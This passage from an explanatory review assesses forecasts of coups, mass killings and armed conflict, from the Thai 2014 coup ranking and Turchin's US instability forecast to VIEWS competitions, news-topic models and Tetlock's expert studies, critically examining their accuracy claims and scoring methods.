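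The team delivered its first report on 8 May 2014, with forecasts for April to September based on data up to March. Two weeks later the Thai army seized power. The team had ranked Thailand fourth among 168 countries. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a post on the team's blog, announced the ranking on the day of the coup and presented it as an answer to people who doubted that anyone could forecast such events.

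A reader objected in the comments that the model had given Thailand only a 9% chance of an irregular change, and that anyone who read *The Economist* could have drawn up a similar list. Beger replied that such events are very rare and that 9% was 50 times the base rate. But he was comparing a six-month probability with a one-month base rate. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so Thailand's estimated risk was about nine times the average. That is still a useful warning, though less remarkable than Beger suggested. The reader's point about *The Economist* is also partly right. Protests in Thailand had been escalating for six months, and the constitutional court had removed the prime minister the day before the team delivered its report.

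In a later version of the forecasts, based on revised data, Thailand is fifth, at 6%. The probabilities for the top twenty countries in that version add up to about 1.2, which means roughly one irregular change would be expected among them. The Thai coup is consistent with that total, but one event cannot show whether the probabilities were accurate.

The revised list ranked Ukraine first, with a 28% chance of a second irregular change of leader between April and September. The first had already happened in February, when an uprising drove out President Viktor Yanukovych. No second one occurred, and Petro Poroshenko took office in the normal way after winning the election in May. The team did find that its estimates for Ukraine rose tenfold between November 2013 and Yanukovych's fall, which is encouraging, but it calculated those estimates afterwards.

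Burkina Faso was not among the twenty. Protesters forced out its president in October 2014, a month after the forecast period ended. Like Ukraine, it reached the top of the list after its leader had fallen, ranking first in the forecasts for early 2015. Such a ranking may be reasonable, since one irregular change is often followed by another, but it is little help in anticipating the first.

### The post-mortem on Yemen

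*When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (Predictive Heuristics, 2015) examines one of the team's failures in detail. Yemen's president, Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi, resigned in January 2015 after Houthi rebels had taken the capital, and later fled to Saudi Arabia. For the first half of 2015, the team had published a list of seven countries where it expected about half of all irregular leadership changes to occur. It had also drawn up a list of the next 25 countries, which raised the expected share to three-quarters. Yemen ranked 33rd, one place below these 32 countries.

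The miss was puzzling because Yemen had ranked third in mid-2014. The team had since added data from the 1990s, when fewer news reports were available for computers to code, which led it to adjust its models and drop some variables. It had also corrected a doubtful figure for the share of Yemenis excluded from power on ethnic grounds. The original data ended in 2010 with a share of zero, but a procedure for filling in missing years had raised it to about 20%. Yemen returned to a high rank only if the team undid all these changes, including the correction.

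The good forecast in 2014 depended partly on a number that was probably wrong. If Hadi had fallen that summer, the forecast for Yemen would have looked successful, and nobody would have had much reason to check it. The case also shows how unstable the rankings were, since a country could drop thirty places because of technical decisions unrelated to events there.

The forecasts did reflect some of the unrest. After mass protests in August 2014, Yemen rose to ninth in the forecasts for September, the month in which the Houthis took the capital. Its rank then fell while the crisis slowly worsened, probably because news reports contained fewer of the events the model counted. The team's data also stopped in December, and the team had not finished this round of forecasts when Hadi resigned. The delay in its regular monthly rounds that year was between five days and two weeks, according to *Lessons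 from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017).

### Coups, mass killing and turns towards autocracy

Jay Ulfelder, who had helped to build the task force's model, published his own list of the countries most likely to have a coup in 2014 and ranked Thailand tenth. His list covered only coups, so the two forecasts were not quite for the same events, but both put Thailand in the riskiest tenth of the world's countries. CoupCast, a later project of the One Earth Future foundation, published monthly estimates of coup risk.

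The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing. It now defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians within a year, targeted as members of a group. This is stricter than the task force's definition, which has no minimum number of deaths. According to the project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019–2020*, just over 1% of countries, or one or two worldwide, have a new mass killing in a given year.

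*A new statistical approach to assessing risks of state-led mass killing* (2014) describes the three statistical models that the project first combined. One followed earlier research on genocide. Another used only the forecast risks of civil war and of a coup attempt, on the theory that governments usually commit mass killings when they feel their power is threatened. The third was a random forest that used the variables from both models and a few others.

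The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015) reports that governments had begun mass killings in Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan over the previous couple of years, and that the project's models had ranked all three countries among the highest risks beforehand. Early in 2014, a separate panel of experts had also picked out Iraq and Myanmar, which came closer than any other countries to a new state-led mass killing that year. The project's staff cautioned that the record was too short to show much, and they were right, because three successes out of three are compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 30%.

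With only one or two cases a year, a longer record takes time to build. The Early Warning Project also changed its methods and began to include killings by rebels and other non-state groups, so its *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* warns against comparing rankings from before 2017 with later ones. Such improvements are sensible, but after each one, evaluators have to start a new record to judge the forecasts.

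The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates how democratic countries are, forecasts a milder kind of event. *Varieties of Forecasts* introduces its estimates of the risk that each of 169 countries will become substantially more authoritarian within two years. Such shifts include gradual declines like those in Hungary and Poland, which the task force would count as adverse regime changes only if they were abrupt. About 4% of countries, or roughly seven, undergo such a shift in a two-year period. The reported accuracy is good, but it was measured on test forecasts, not on published forecasts scored after the event.

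### Turchin's forecast of instability in the United States

The best-known forecast of instability in a rich democracy came from Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he wrote that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He based this on structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone had developed well before leading the work on the task force's 2010 model. According to the theory, pressure on a society builds slowly and can be measured, but the event that sets off unrest is almost unpredictable.

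Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out the model. Its Political Stress Indicator is the product of three quantities:

- Mass mobilization potential = (1/*w*) × the share of people living in cities × the share aged 20 to 29, where *w* is workers' wages relative to GDP per head.
- Elite mobilization potential = (1/*ε*) × (*e*/*s*), where *ε* is the average income of the elite relative to GDP per head, *e* is the elite's share of the population and *s* is the number of government jobs per head.
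- State fiscal distress = public debt as a share of GDP × the share of people who distrust the government.

The middle quantity represents elite overproduction, meaning that more people want elite positions than the society can provide. In the model, when wages lag behind economic growth, more of the gains go to the top and more people rise into the elite. The elite's share of the population, *e*, changes at the rate μ₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*, where *w*₀ is the wage level at which the share would stay constant and μ₀ sets the speed. The growing elite divides what workers do not receive, so its average income is *ε* = (1 − *λw*)/*e*, where *λ* is the share of the population in the labour force. Eventually too many people compete for the money and offices available, and some of those who lose out turn against the system and recruit support among discontented workers.

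Because the three quantities are multiplied, moderate changes can have a large combined effect. If each rises by half, the indicator more than triples.

Turchin and Korotayev scored the forecast against a standard international data set that counts anti-government demonstrations and riots of about 100 people or more. Both rose roughly tenfold in the United States after 2010, and they also rose sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast had been accurate. It deserves credit because unrest in these countries had been declining for decades, so extrapolating the trend would have predicted more calm.

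The forecast was also easy to satisfy. The letter gave no probability, no measure of instability and no size for the increase, and Turchin published the full model only later, as *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (Turchin, 2020) explains. Unrest in 2010 was so low that it had far more room to rise than to fall. Turchin and Korotayev chose the measure themselves after most of the decade had passed. They left out revolutions, purges and major government crises because these are too rare in rich democracies to analyse, so they scored the forecast on the mildest forms of instability. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as common as riots, and nothing in these counts amounts to an instability onset.

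The counts are less certain than they appear. Turchin and Korotayev checked them against a separate database of American political violence and found similar trends, but that comparison ends in 2010, before the decade they were evaluating. Their main data end in 2018, so their evaluation does not cover the unrest of 2020, which they discuss only in a postscript.

The similar rise in protest in all five countries is also ambiguous evidence. Turchin and Korotayev present it as further support, but they had detailed models only for the United States and Britain, and the British one dates from 2017. A shared cause, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, could explain a simultaneous rise just as well as pressures that had built up separately in each country could.

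Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, tested the theory's explanation of the American trend and found the data did not support it. The theory blames falling relative wages on an oversupply of labour. Georgescu cites earlier research comparing 500 groups of American workers, which found that automation accounts for 63% of the variation in wages between 1980 and 2016, and labour supply for about 11%. Elite incomes also kept rising as relative wages fell, whereas the theory predicts that they will rise and then fall as the elite becomes overcrowded. The incomes of new law graduates, whom Turchin treats as typical aspirants to the elite, dropped after the 2008 crisis but by 2019 were about 50% above their earlier level.

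Georgescu accepts that the Political Stress Indicator rose but attributes the rise to inequality. This is plausible because the relative wage affects both the mass and the elite components in the indicator's formulas. Turchin may therefore have been right about the direction of American politics for the wrong reason. The reason matters for future uses of the model, since a society with growing inequality but no surplus of frustrated graduates would be dangerous on Georgescu's reading and fairly safe on Turchin's.

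Independent tests of this kind are scarce. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) found 35 works devoted mainly to structural-demographic theory. Sixteen applied it to particular cases, and only two set out to test it: Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of their own forecast, and Georgescu's paper. Most of the sixteen reported that the theory fitted but didn't say what would have counted as a bad fit.

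In *Using AI to model future societal instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder (2025) offer an alternative to Turchin's forecast but do not test his. They expect the main strain to come from ageing populations, because governments will have to pay for more pensions and health care with fewer workers to tax. They predict a fiscal crisis in China, where the working-age share of the population is projected to fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, but expect the United States to stay fairly stable. To make the forecast, they extend recent trends in government budgets in a straight line to 2050 and compare the result with the answer that Claude, an AI model, gave to a single prompt.

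The two sides also mean different things by instability. Turchin counts Donald Trump's rise and European populism as part of a crisis, but Zeng and colleagues do not regard them as one, so in 2035 both sides could claim that the same events proved them right. Zeng and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments in which researchers register their predictions in advance.

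## Systems fed by news and event data

Structural models such as the task force's rely on traits that change slowly. Since the 2000s, governments and researchers have therefore built systems that process daily news by computer, hoping that a rise in protests, threats and clashes would show when a crisis was coming.

Some evidence suggested that news could help forecast conflict. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) describes a search of Google's archive of over 60 million newspaper pages for conflict-related news in every week since 1902. Such news became more frequent well before wars between states. It also gave earlier warning than existing models, even after the researchers took regime type, relative power and military spending into account. But wars between states are easier to forecast from news than coups are, because governments usually quarrel in public before they fight, while people planning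 a coup try to keep it secret.

### From news reports to event data

Event data record who did what to whom, when and where. Software looks in each news report for an actor, an action and a target, and translates them into standard codes. If a report said that Thai police fired tear gas at demonstrators in Bangkok, the software would store the police as the actor, repression as the action and the demonstrators as the target, along with the date and place. Many outlets report the same clash, so a further step is meant to remove duplicates. Researchers then count the events of each type by country and month, and use the counts as variables in a forecasting model.

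Other data sets rely on people to read the reports. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose death counts many conflict forecasters now use, issues provisional figures within about a month, whereas national statistics on health or education can arrive years late.

Both kinds of data depend on what journalists cover. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) note in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that the recorded details of violent events have proved reasonably accurate, but that it is hard to establish how much violence goes unreported. A rise in recorded events may therefore reflect more unrest or only more news coverage.

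### Three early systems

The US military's research agency, DARPA, started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. In its first phase, three teams competed to forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic or religious violence, and domestic and international crises in 29 countries of Asia and the Pacific. A team led by Lockheed Martin won, with a reported accuracy of more than 80% on past data. This is weak evidence that the system could predict new crises, because several insurgencies in the region had lasted for decades and a forecast of no change would also have been right most of the time.

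ICEWS had more lasting influence as a source of data. The Duke University team used its event counts to make six-month forecasts of irregular leadership change, which ranked Thailand fourth before the 2014 coup. Those forecasts test the data better than the original contest did, and their record was mixed.

A team led from Virginia Tech built EMBERS for the US intelligence agencies' research arm to forecast protests in ten Latin American countries. From November 2012 the system issued warnings around the clock, using news, blogs, Twitter posts and economic indicators. Each warning gave a date, a place, the kind of people who would protest and their grievance. A separate team at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, scored the warnings against a list of actual protests. EMBERS did better than forecasts based only on how often protests usually occurred, and it correctly forecast the rise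 and fall of protests in Brazil in June 2013.

This is good evidence that fast data can help with timing, because the developers issued the forecasts in advance and outsiders scored them. However, protests are common in Latin America, so EMBERS had far more examples to learn from than the 141 instability episodes on the task force's list. Most protests also leave the government in place. Brazil's president, for example, stayed in office through the 2013 protests and won re-election the next year.

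In 2021 two International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists, Chris Redl and Sandile Hlatshwayo, published a machine-learning model with a longer horizon. It forecasts social unrest a year ahead in 125 countries, using more than 340 economic, social and political indicators. It correctly forecast unrest about two-thirds of the time, but without the number of false alarms, it is hard to tell how useful that would be to a government. The most influential predictors included high existing unrest, rising food prices and the spread of mobile phones. Inflation had added nothing significant to the task force's model, perhaps because civil wars respond to prices less directly than riots do.

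### Topics from four million newspaper articles

Event coding requires someone to decide beforehand which events matter. Mueller and Rauh avoided this by using the whole text of about 4.3 million articles published between 1989 and 2020. Just over 80% came from BBC Monitoring, which translates broadcasts, newspapers and social media from more than 150 countries. The rest came from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and LatinNews.

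They first condensed the articles with a topic model, which treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words that tend to occur together. In one of their 30 topics, the most probable words include "attack", "kill" and "police". In another, they include "trade", "agreement" and "export". The model finds these topics without any information about which ones relate to conflict.

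Mueller and Rauh then calculated each topic's share of the news about each country in each month. They also kept a running total of these shares from earlier months, in which each month counted 20% less than the one after it. They combined these figures with the volume of news and three measures of past violence: the time since the last month with any conflict deaths, with at least 50 and with at least 500.

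Mueller and Rauh fed all of this into a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts cases using up to eight yes-or-no questions in a row. The early questions are mostly about past violence, and the later ones are more often about the news. A country that has been peaceful for decades gets a low risk from the early questions, and the news topics then raise or lower it. They refitted the model every month from 2005 to 2020, using only information available at the time, and forecast whether violence would break out the following month.

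The table gives the AUC for three versions of the model. Hard onsets here are outbreaks after at least ten years without a conflict death.

| Information used | All outbreaks | Hard onsets |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence only | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics only | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

For hard onsets, past violence predicted no better than guessing, and all of the combined model's skill came from news topics. The confidence interval for the combined model's AUC is wide, from 0.71 to 0.86, because such outbreaks are rare, but it is well above 0.5, the score for guessing. When Mueller and Rauh forecast a year ahead instead of a month, the combined model's AUC for hard onsets was 0.71.

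Reports about terrorism were almost twice as common before hard onsets as in peaceful months. News about trade, transport and the economy became less common. A fall in ordinary business news can therefore be a warning sign that a system limited to counting clashes and threats would miss.

Mueller and Rauh also tried variables much like those in the task force's 2010 model. On the cases with complete data, these variables had an AUC of 0.69 for hard onsets, compared with 0.82 for news topics. The confidence intervals overlap, so news topics were probably, but not certainly, better. Adding these variables to the combined model did not consistently improve it.

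The choice of method also mattered. With the same information, a standard regression had an AUC of only 0.64 for hard onsets, and a neural network had 0.54. Mueller and Rauh preferred the random forest partly because it did best in these tests, so its reported accuracy may be slightly too high. Another method based on decision trees reached 0.81, so the finding does not depend on one algorithm.

Individual cases show the model's limits. It gave no warning of the violence in Belarus in August 2020. It registered the political crisis in Lesotho in 2014, which included an alleged coup attempt, but no conflict death followed, so the warning counts as a false alarm. For long periods before violence began in Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimated risk was above the level at which Mueller and Rauh calculated that prevention would be worthwhile.

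### Precision with and without recent conflict

An AUC of 0.79 can still mean many false alarms when outbreaks are rare. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024), in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, report precision and recall for a later version, which they update monthly on a public website. It uses over six million articles and 15 topics to forecast conflict 12 months ahead. Armed conflict here means at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, and a hard onset is an outbreak after more than five years of peace.

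| | Recall | Precision | False alarms for every 100 onsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All onsets | about 50% | just over 80% | about 12 |
| Hard onsets | about 20% | about 20% | about 80 |

Other cut-offs would give other combinations, but the difference is large. For hard onsets, the model would catch 20 of every 100 and raise four false alarms for each one it caught. That is still useful, because only a few per cent of such cases have an onset within a year, so an alarm means a risk several times the average. An alarm may justify sending a diplomat to investigate, though few governments would send troops because of one.

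Mueller and colleagues found no marked decline in their model's AUC between 2010 and 2023, even for hard onsets, although the period included the Arab uprisings and the pandemic. The task force's model did much worse over part of the same period. One likely reason for the difference is that Mueller and colleagues refit their model every month, so it can adjust when the warning signs change. However, they used data from 2010 to 2015 to choose some of its settings, so only the later years are a clean test. The model leaves out invasions of one country by another.

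### Why past violence explains most of the apparent skill

The same forecasts from past violence had an AUC of 0.92 for all outbreaks and 0.53 for hard ones because different countries were being compared. Most outbreaks closely follow earlier fighting, and most stable cases are countries long at peace, so the date of the last conflict death is usually enough to rank a country with an outbreak above a stable one. That date is nearly useless for ranking countries that have all been peaceful for a decade.

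Mueller and Rauh found that past violence lost its advantage over news topics as a predictor when they left out outbreaks that closely followed earlier ones. Once they had excluded outbreaks within about 30 months of the last conflict, forecasts based on news topics alone were better than those based on past violence.

Past violence helps predict future violence partly because wars tend to resume. It is also a proxy for things that nobody measures well, such as the strength of a rebel group or the hatred between two communities, since these have already led to killing. Mittermaier and colleagues add that conflict history is often the only information that is both detailed and up to date. A model therefore has little else from which to learn why violence rose in a particular district in a particular month.

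Mueller and colleagues publish forecasts of local violence for grid cells about 55 kilometres across. The first three months of published forecasts had an AUC of 0.97. At a cut-off that caught half of the cells with violence, about three-quarters of the alarms were correct. These figures are impressive for forecasts made in advance, but they include places where fighting was already going on.

Leaving past violence out of a forecasting model can make it more sensitive to change. Mueller and colleagues tested this on forecasts of how violent the next three months would be. Their model based on news alone caught 82% of escalations, compared with 71% for the model that also used past violence. But it wrongly predicted a change in 48% of the cases where none occurred, compared with 13% for the combined model. In their data, the news model caught about 1,100 escalations and wrongly predicted a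 change about 10,000 times, while the combined model caught about 950 and wrongly predicted a change about 2,800 times. They recommend the combined model for general use and the news model for anyone looking for surprises in countries that seem safe.

### VIEWS and its first competition

VIEWS, the system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, has published monthly forecasts since June 2018. It first forecast the probability of three kinds of violence in Africa, up to 36 months ahead, for countries and grid cells. It later switched to forecasting the number of deaths and extended its country forecasts worldwide. Its forecasts combine many models that draw on conflict history, politics, geography and the economy.

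Many of these forecasts are sensible but unsurprising. Hegre forecast near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for 2020 to 2022, and reported some signs of falling risk in Cameroon and Mozambique. But in August 2020, insurgents in Mozambique captured the port of Mocímboa da Praia.

*The geometry of conflict* gives a local example of how closely the forecasts follow recent violence. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells along the border between Kenya and Somalia, but only seven cells had that many. The forecast looked like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths, with high numbers where most people had died and lower numbers in the surrounding cells.

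The VIEWS team held a competition to find out whether anyone could forecast changes better. Researchers had to submit forecasts by September 2020 of how the number of deaths in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021, both by country and by grid cell. A forecaster who expected last month's number to continue would have predicted zero change everywhere.

The organisers have described the results in two different ways. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, wrote that models could predict changes better than a baseline, and that an average of all the entries was significantly better than the typical entry. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) states that most entries were less accurate than a forecast of no change on common measures. Both statements can be true if a few entries beat the baseline,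 but the second is more informative about the field because it covers most of the competitors. Even the most sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

### The second competition

The organisers suspected that asking for a single number was part of the problem. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a steady toll of one or two deaths have about the same average, but a government would want to know which it faced. In the second competition, teams therefore had to estimate the probability of every possible number of deaths, usually by submitting up to 1,000 simulated outcomes for each place and month.

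Thirteen teams took part. They forecast July 2024 to June 2025 from data that ended in April 2024, and also made test forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023. Their methods included neural networks, news topics and searches for similar past patterns.

Hegre and colleagues compared the entries with simple benchmarks. One always predicted zero deaths. Another, called "conflictology", gave each of the country's last 12 monthly death counts an equal chance of recurring in any future month. If a country had nine months without deaths and three months with 40, 60 and 100, the forecast for every future month was a 75% chance of no deaths and a one-in-twelve chance of each of the other numbers. A version for grid cells added the histories of neighbouring cells. Conflictology cannot forecast an outbreak in a country that had no deaths in the previous year. But it needs no theory or data on politics,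 so a complicated model that cannot beat it is of little use.

The main measure of accuracy was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let *F*(*x*) be the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, and *y* the number that occurred. Then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*,

where 1[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The score extends the Brier score from a yes-or-no event to a range of numbers, and it penalizes a forecast more the further its probability lies from what happened. On average, forecasters do best by reporting their honest probabilities.

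But for rare events, the reward for honesty is small. Suppose a district has a 10% chance of 100 deaths and otherwise has none:

| | No deaths (90%) | 100 deaths (10%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast of 10% | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Always zero | 0 | 100 | 10 |

When the risk is 10%, a forecaster who knows the exact risk and reports it scores only 10% better than someone who always predicts peace. At a risk of 1%, the advantage falls to 1%. In examples of this kind, the advantage always equals the risk.

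*The geometry of conflict* warns that models trained to reduce average error will rarely predict an onset. If a model must give a single number and is scored on absolute error, its best forecast is zero whenever the chance of deaths is below half. The CRPS encourages a model to show a 1% risk, but improving that estimate will hardly change its overall score. A team could improve its score more by slightly improving its forecast of the death toll in Sudan than by predicting a new war elsewhere.

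### The results

Mittermaier and colleagues entered a model for grid cells in Africa and the Middle East. One part estimates the chance of any deaths in a cell, and another estimates how many deaths there would be if any occurred. If the chance is 5%, 50 of the 1,000 simulated outcomes come from the second part and the other 950 are zeros. The table compares the model's CRPS in the six test years with the scores of the best benchmark that replays history and of always predicting zero.

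| Year | Mittermaier and colleagues | Best history benchmark | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.940 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 1.138 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 0.224 |

The model beat the best history benchmark every year, by 10% in 2018, about 4% to 5% in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and less than half a per cent in 2021 and 2022. It also ranked first among the entries for grid cells in the VIEWS team's evaluation of the forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. This second result is more important because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit those months.

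The model may improve on replaying history by more than the small margins suggest. More than 99% of cells have no deaths in a typical month, so nearly all forecasts are easy and any improvement almost disappears in the average. Simulations by Mittermaier and colleagues suggested that small differences in the score can reflect sizeable differences in quality. When they ranked the forecasts only for countries and years with some violence, their models clearly outperformed the benchmarks.

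The scores rise almost tenfold between 2019 and 2021, mainly because far more people died, many of them in the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Across the six years, the correlation between the model's score and the number of deaths was 0.99998. The score can therefore be used to compare models in the same year, but not to judge whether forecasting has improved.

Forecasts based on past violence can also fail when a war ends. For 2023, a benchmark that repeated each cell's deaths from the previous year scored more than twice as badly as one that always predicted zero. The first benchmark's data stopped in October 2022, and the Tigray war ended that November, so it probably predicted another year of mass death in Tigray.

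Like earlier systems, the model predicted where people would die better than when. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of its simulated outcomes for 2018 were zero deaths, but a significant number of people were killed. It also overestimated the risk in quiet cells near active fighting.

Wars already under way dominate scores based on death counts. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests another model against VIEWS, reports conflict deaths for August 2024 to July 2025, almost the same period as the competition. Seventy-seven countries had at least one. Ukraine had 57,166, Israel and the Palestinian territories together 17,427, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 14,537 and Sudan 10,506. The wars in these places had all begun before the teams submitted their forecasts.

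### Agreement between systems and the newest models

Rød and colleagues found that early-warning systems overlap significantly in the countries they rate as most at risk. This is reassuring if a government only wants a list of dangerous places. But it is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent systems would be, because many of them are trained on the same records of past violence and so could all miss the same new war.

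The review also called for more open data and code, but some obstacles are legal. Mueller and Rauh could offer to share their topics and programs but not the articles, which are under copyright, so other researchers cannot fully check how the choice of sources affects the forecasts.

Several of the strongest recent results come from models that use only data on past violence. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) introduces HydraNet, a neural network that learns how violence spreads over space and time. It beat the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used political and economic data, for each of three kinds of violence. The comparison used average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. A forecast of no change remained competitive with both models on the Brier score.

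The model in *The geometry of conflict* finds past episodes in which deaths spread across places and months in a similar way to a current one, even if they unfolded faster or over a larger area, and forecasts from what happened next. Along the Kenyan border, it predicted more than seven deaths in eight cells, close to the actual count of seven cells. Overall, it was more accurate than VIEWS. But it starts by locating deaths in the previous 12 months, so it has no pattern to match in a country at peace.

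These models are advances for aid agencies that need to know where an existing war will spread. They are much less useful for forecasting a first outbreak, for which news still seems the more promising source. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) argues that topic models use only a small part of what the news contains, because they reduce thousands of articles to the shares of perhaps 15 to 25 topics. Those shares could look much the same whether the president dismissed the head of the army or the reverse. The paper instead uses transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to represent the individual actors in the text.

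## Human forecasters and language models: scored judgements on politics and on AI

A statistical model can use only what someone has turned into data. A person who follows a country closely may also know that its soldiers have gone unpaid or that its president is ill. Such knowledge ought to help most in predicting first outbreaks in calm countries, where the models do worst. Researchers have scored many thousands of human forecasts about politics, and recently many by language models, but very few concern a coup, a civil war or the fall of a government.

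### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of expert forecasts. Beginning in the 1980s, he asked 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to estimate the probability of events one, three or five years ahead. A typical question offered three outcomes: no change, an increase or a decrease in something such as economic growth or political freedom. The experts answered questions inside and outside their own fields. Tetlock compared their answers with simple rules, such as giving each outcome a probability equal to its past frequency, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

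Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. Specialists also struggled to beat extrapolation from past frequencies on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

An expert who can tell which governments are fragile may still score worse than simple extrapolation if overconfident. Suppose that 20 of 100 leaders will fall. A forecaster who gives every leader a 20% chance of falling gets a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). An expert gives 20 leaders a 90% chance and the other 80 a 10% chance, and ten leaders fall in each group. The leaders the expert picked were four times as likely to fall as the rest, but the expert scores 0.17, slightly worse than the first forecaster. The expert would have scored 0.14 by giving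 the two groups probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, the rates at which they fell.

Tetlock and colleagues reject the claim, common in popular accounts, that his study found experts no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. They also deny that it proved forecasts beyond five years futile, since its main part had no data on such forecasts.

A small side project did have such data. In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 forecasters how likely it was that borders would change or regions break away in 40 cases, within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 nine of the 40 changes had happened, including the secession of South Sudan and changes to Russia's borders with Georgia and Ukraine. These questions are closely related to sudden instability because the contested break-up of a state counts as an adverse regime change.

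Nine of the forecasters had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. Their average Brier score was 0.097, compared with 0.092 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than the 0.128 they would have scored by always giving the overall frequency of change. But on the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.034 and the others 0.057. This may be because a weapons programme takes years and needs recognizable equipment, which gives specialists something to observe, while a secession may depend on a war or a crisis in the capital that has not yet begun.

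The forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Such large steps are a serious weakness in a study of rare events, because at the task force's base rate of 1.9% a year, an accurate one-year forecast for an average country would round to zero. Yet if the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one onset in *T* years is 1 − (1 − 0.019)^*T*, which is about 17% over ten years and 38% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how quickly such risk accumulates.

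### Bueno de Mesquita's reply

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita agreed with Tetlock about experts but thought that some models did much better. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he argued that experts know facts, but that turning facts into predictions takes a theory of how people bargain.

His own model uses experts only as a source of data. They list everyone with a stake in a decision and estimate each one's influence, preferred outcome on a numerical scale and degree of concern about the issue. A later version adds willingness to compromise. The program then simulates rounds of bargaining to predict the outcome. A much simpler forecast uses the same information without any bargaining:

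predicted outcome = Σ(influence × concern × position) / Σ(influence × concern).

On 162 decisions of the European Union, the average error was 22.8% for the later version and 22.5% for this weighted average. Bueno de Mesquita replied that most of these decisions did not suit the model and that data on willingness to compromise were missing. On the nine decisions with complete data, the model did better, with an error of 8.9% compared with 11.8% for the weighted average, but nine cases is a small sample.

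The best-known evidence for the model comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. He reported that the model and the experts who supplied its data both predicted the right direction about 90% of the time, but that the model predicted the exact outcome in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the experts. The CIA's questions included whether China would face serious internal instability in 1989 and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. Most of the other questions that Bueno de Mesquita lists concern policies, elections and negotiations. The hit rates cover all these subjects together, so we can't tell much from them about how well the model forecasts breakdowns.

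Bueno de Mesquita also tested whether the model could have predicted changes of regime between 1980 and 2008 from data for 1980:

| | Regime changed | Regime did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted change | 70 | 6 |
| Model predicted no change | 2 | 20 |

Only 8 of the 98 predictions were wrong, far fewer than in an earlier statistical study. But 72 of the 98 regimes changed in those 28 years, and a prediction of change counted as correct no matter when in that period the change came. Predicting change for every regime except full democracies might have worked as well. The model predicted no change for 22 countries, and the paper's data show exactly 22 that began with a perfect democracy score and no flexibility to change. If these are the same countries, the simpler rule would have made the same 98 predictions.

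The model looks less accurate in a year-by-year comparison. In the 1980s its average error was 16 points on a 100-point scale of democracy, twice that of a forecast of no change. In the 1990s and 2000s its average error was smaller than the no-change forecast's. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the model was ahead of events and that the end of the Cold War then proved it right. That is a reasonable defence of a long-term planning tool, but a warning of sudden collapse is almost useless if it comes ten years early.

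### The intelligence agencies' tournament

The research arm of the US intelligence agencies, which also paid for EMBERS, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, trained some of them in probability and assigned some to work in groups. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed. Each year the project put the most accurate 2% into teams of "superforecasters", who did better than the rest in later years too. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average, so this is good evidence of lasting skill.

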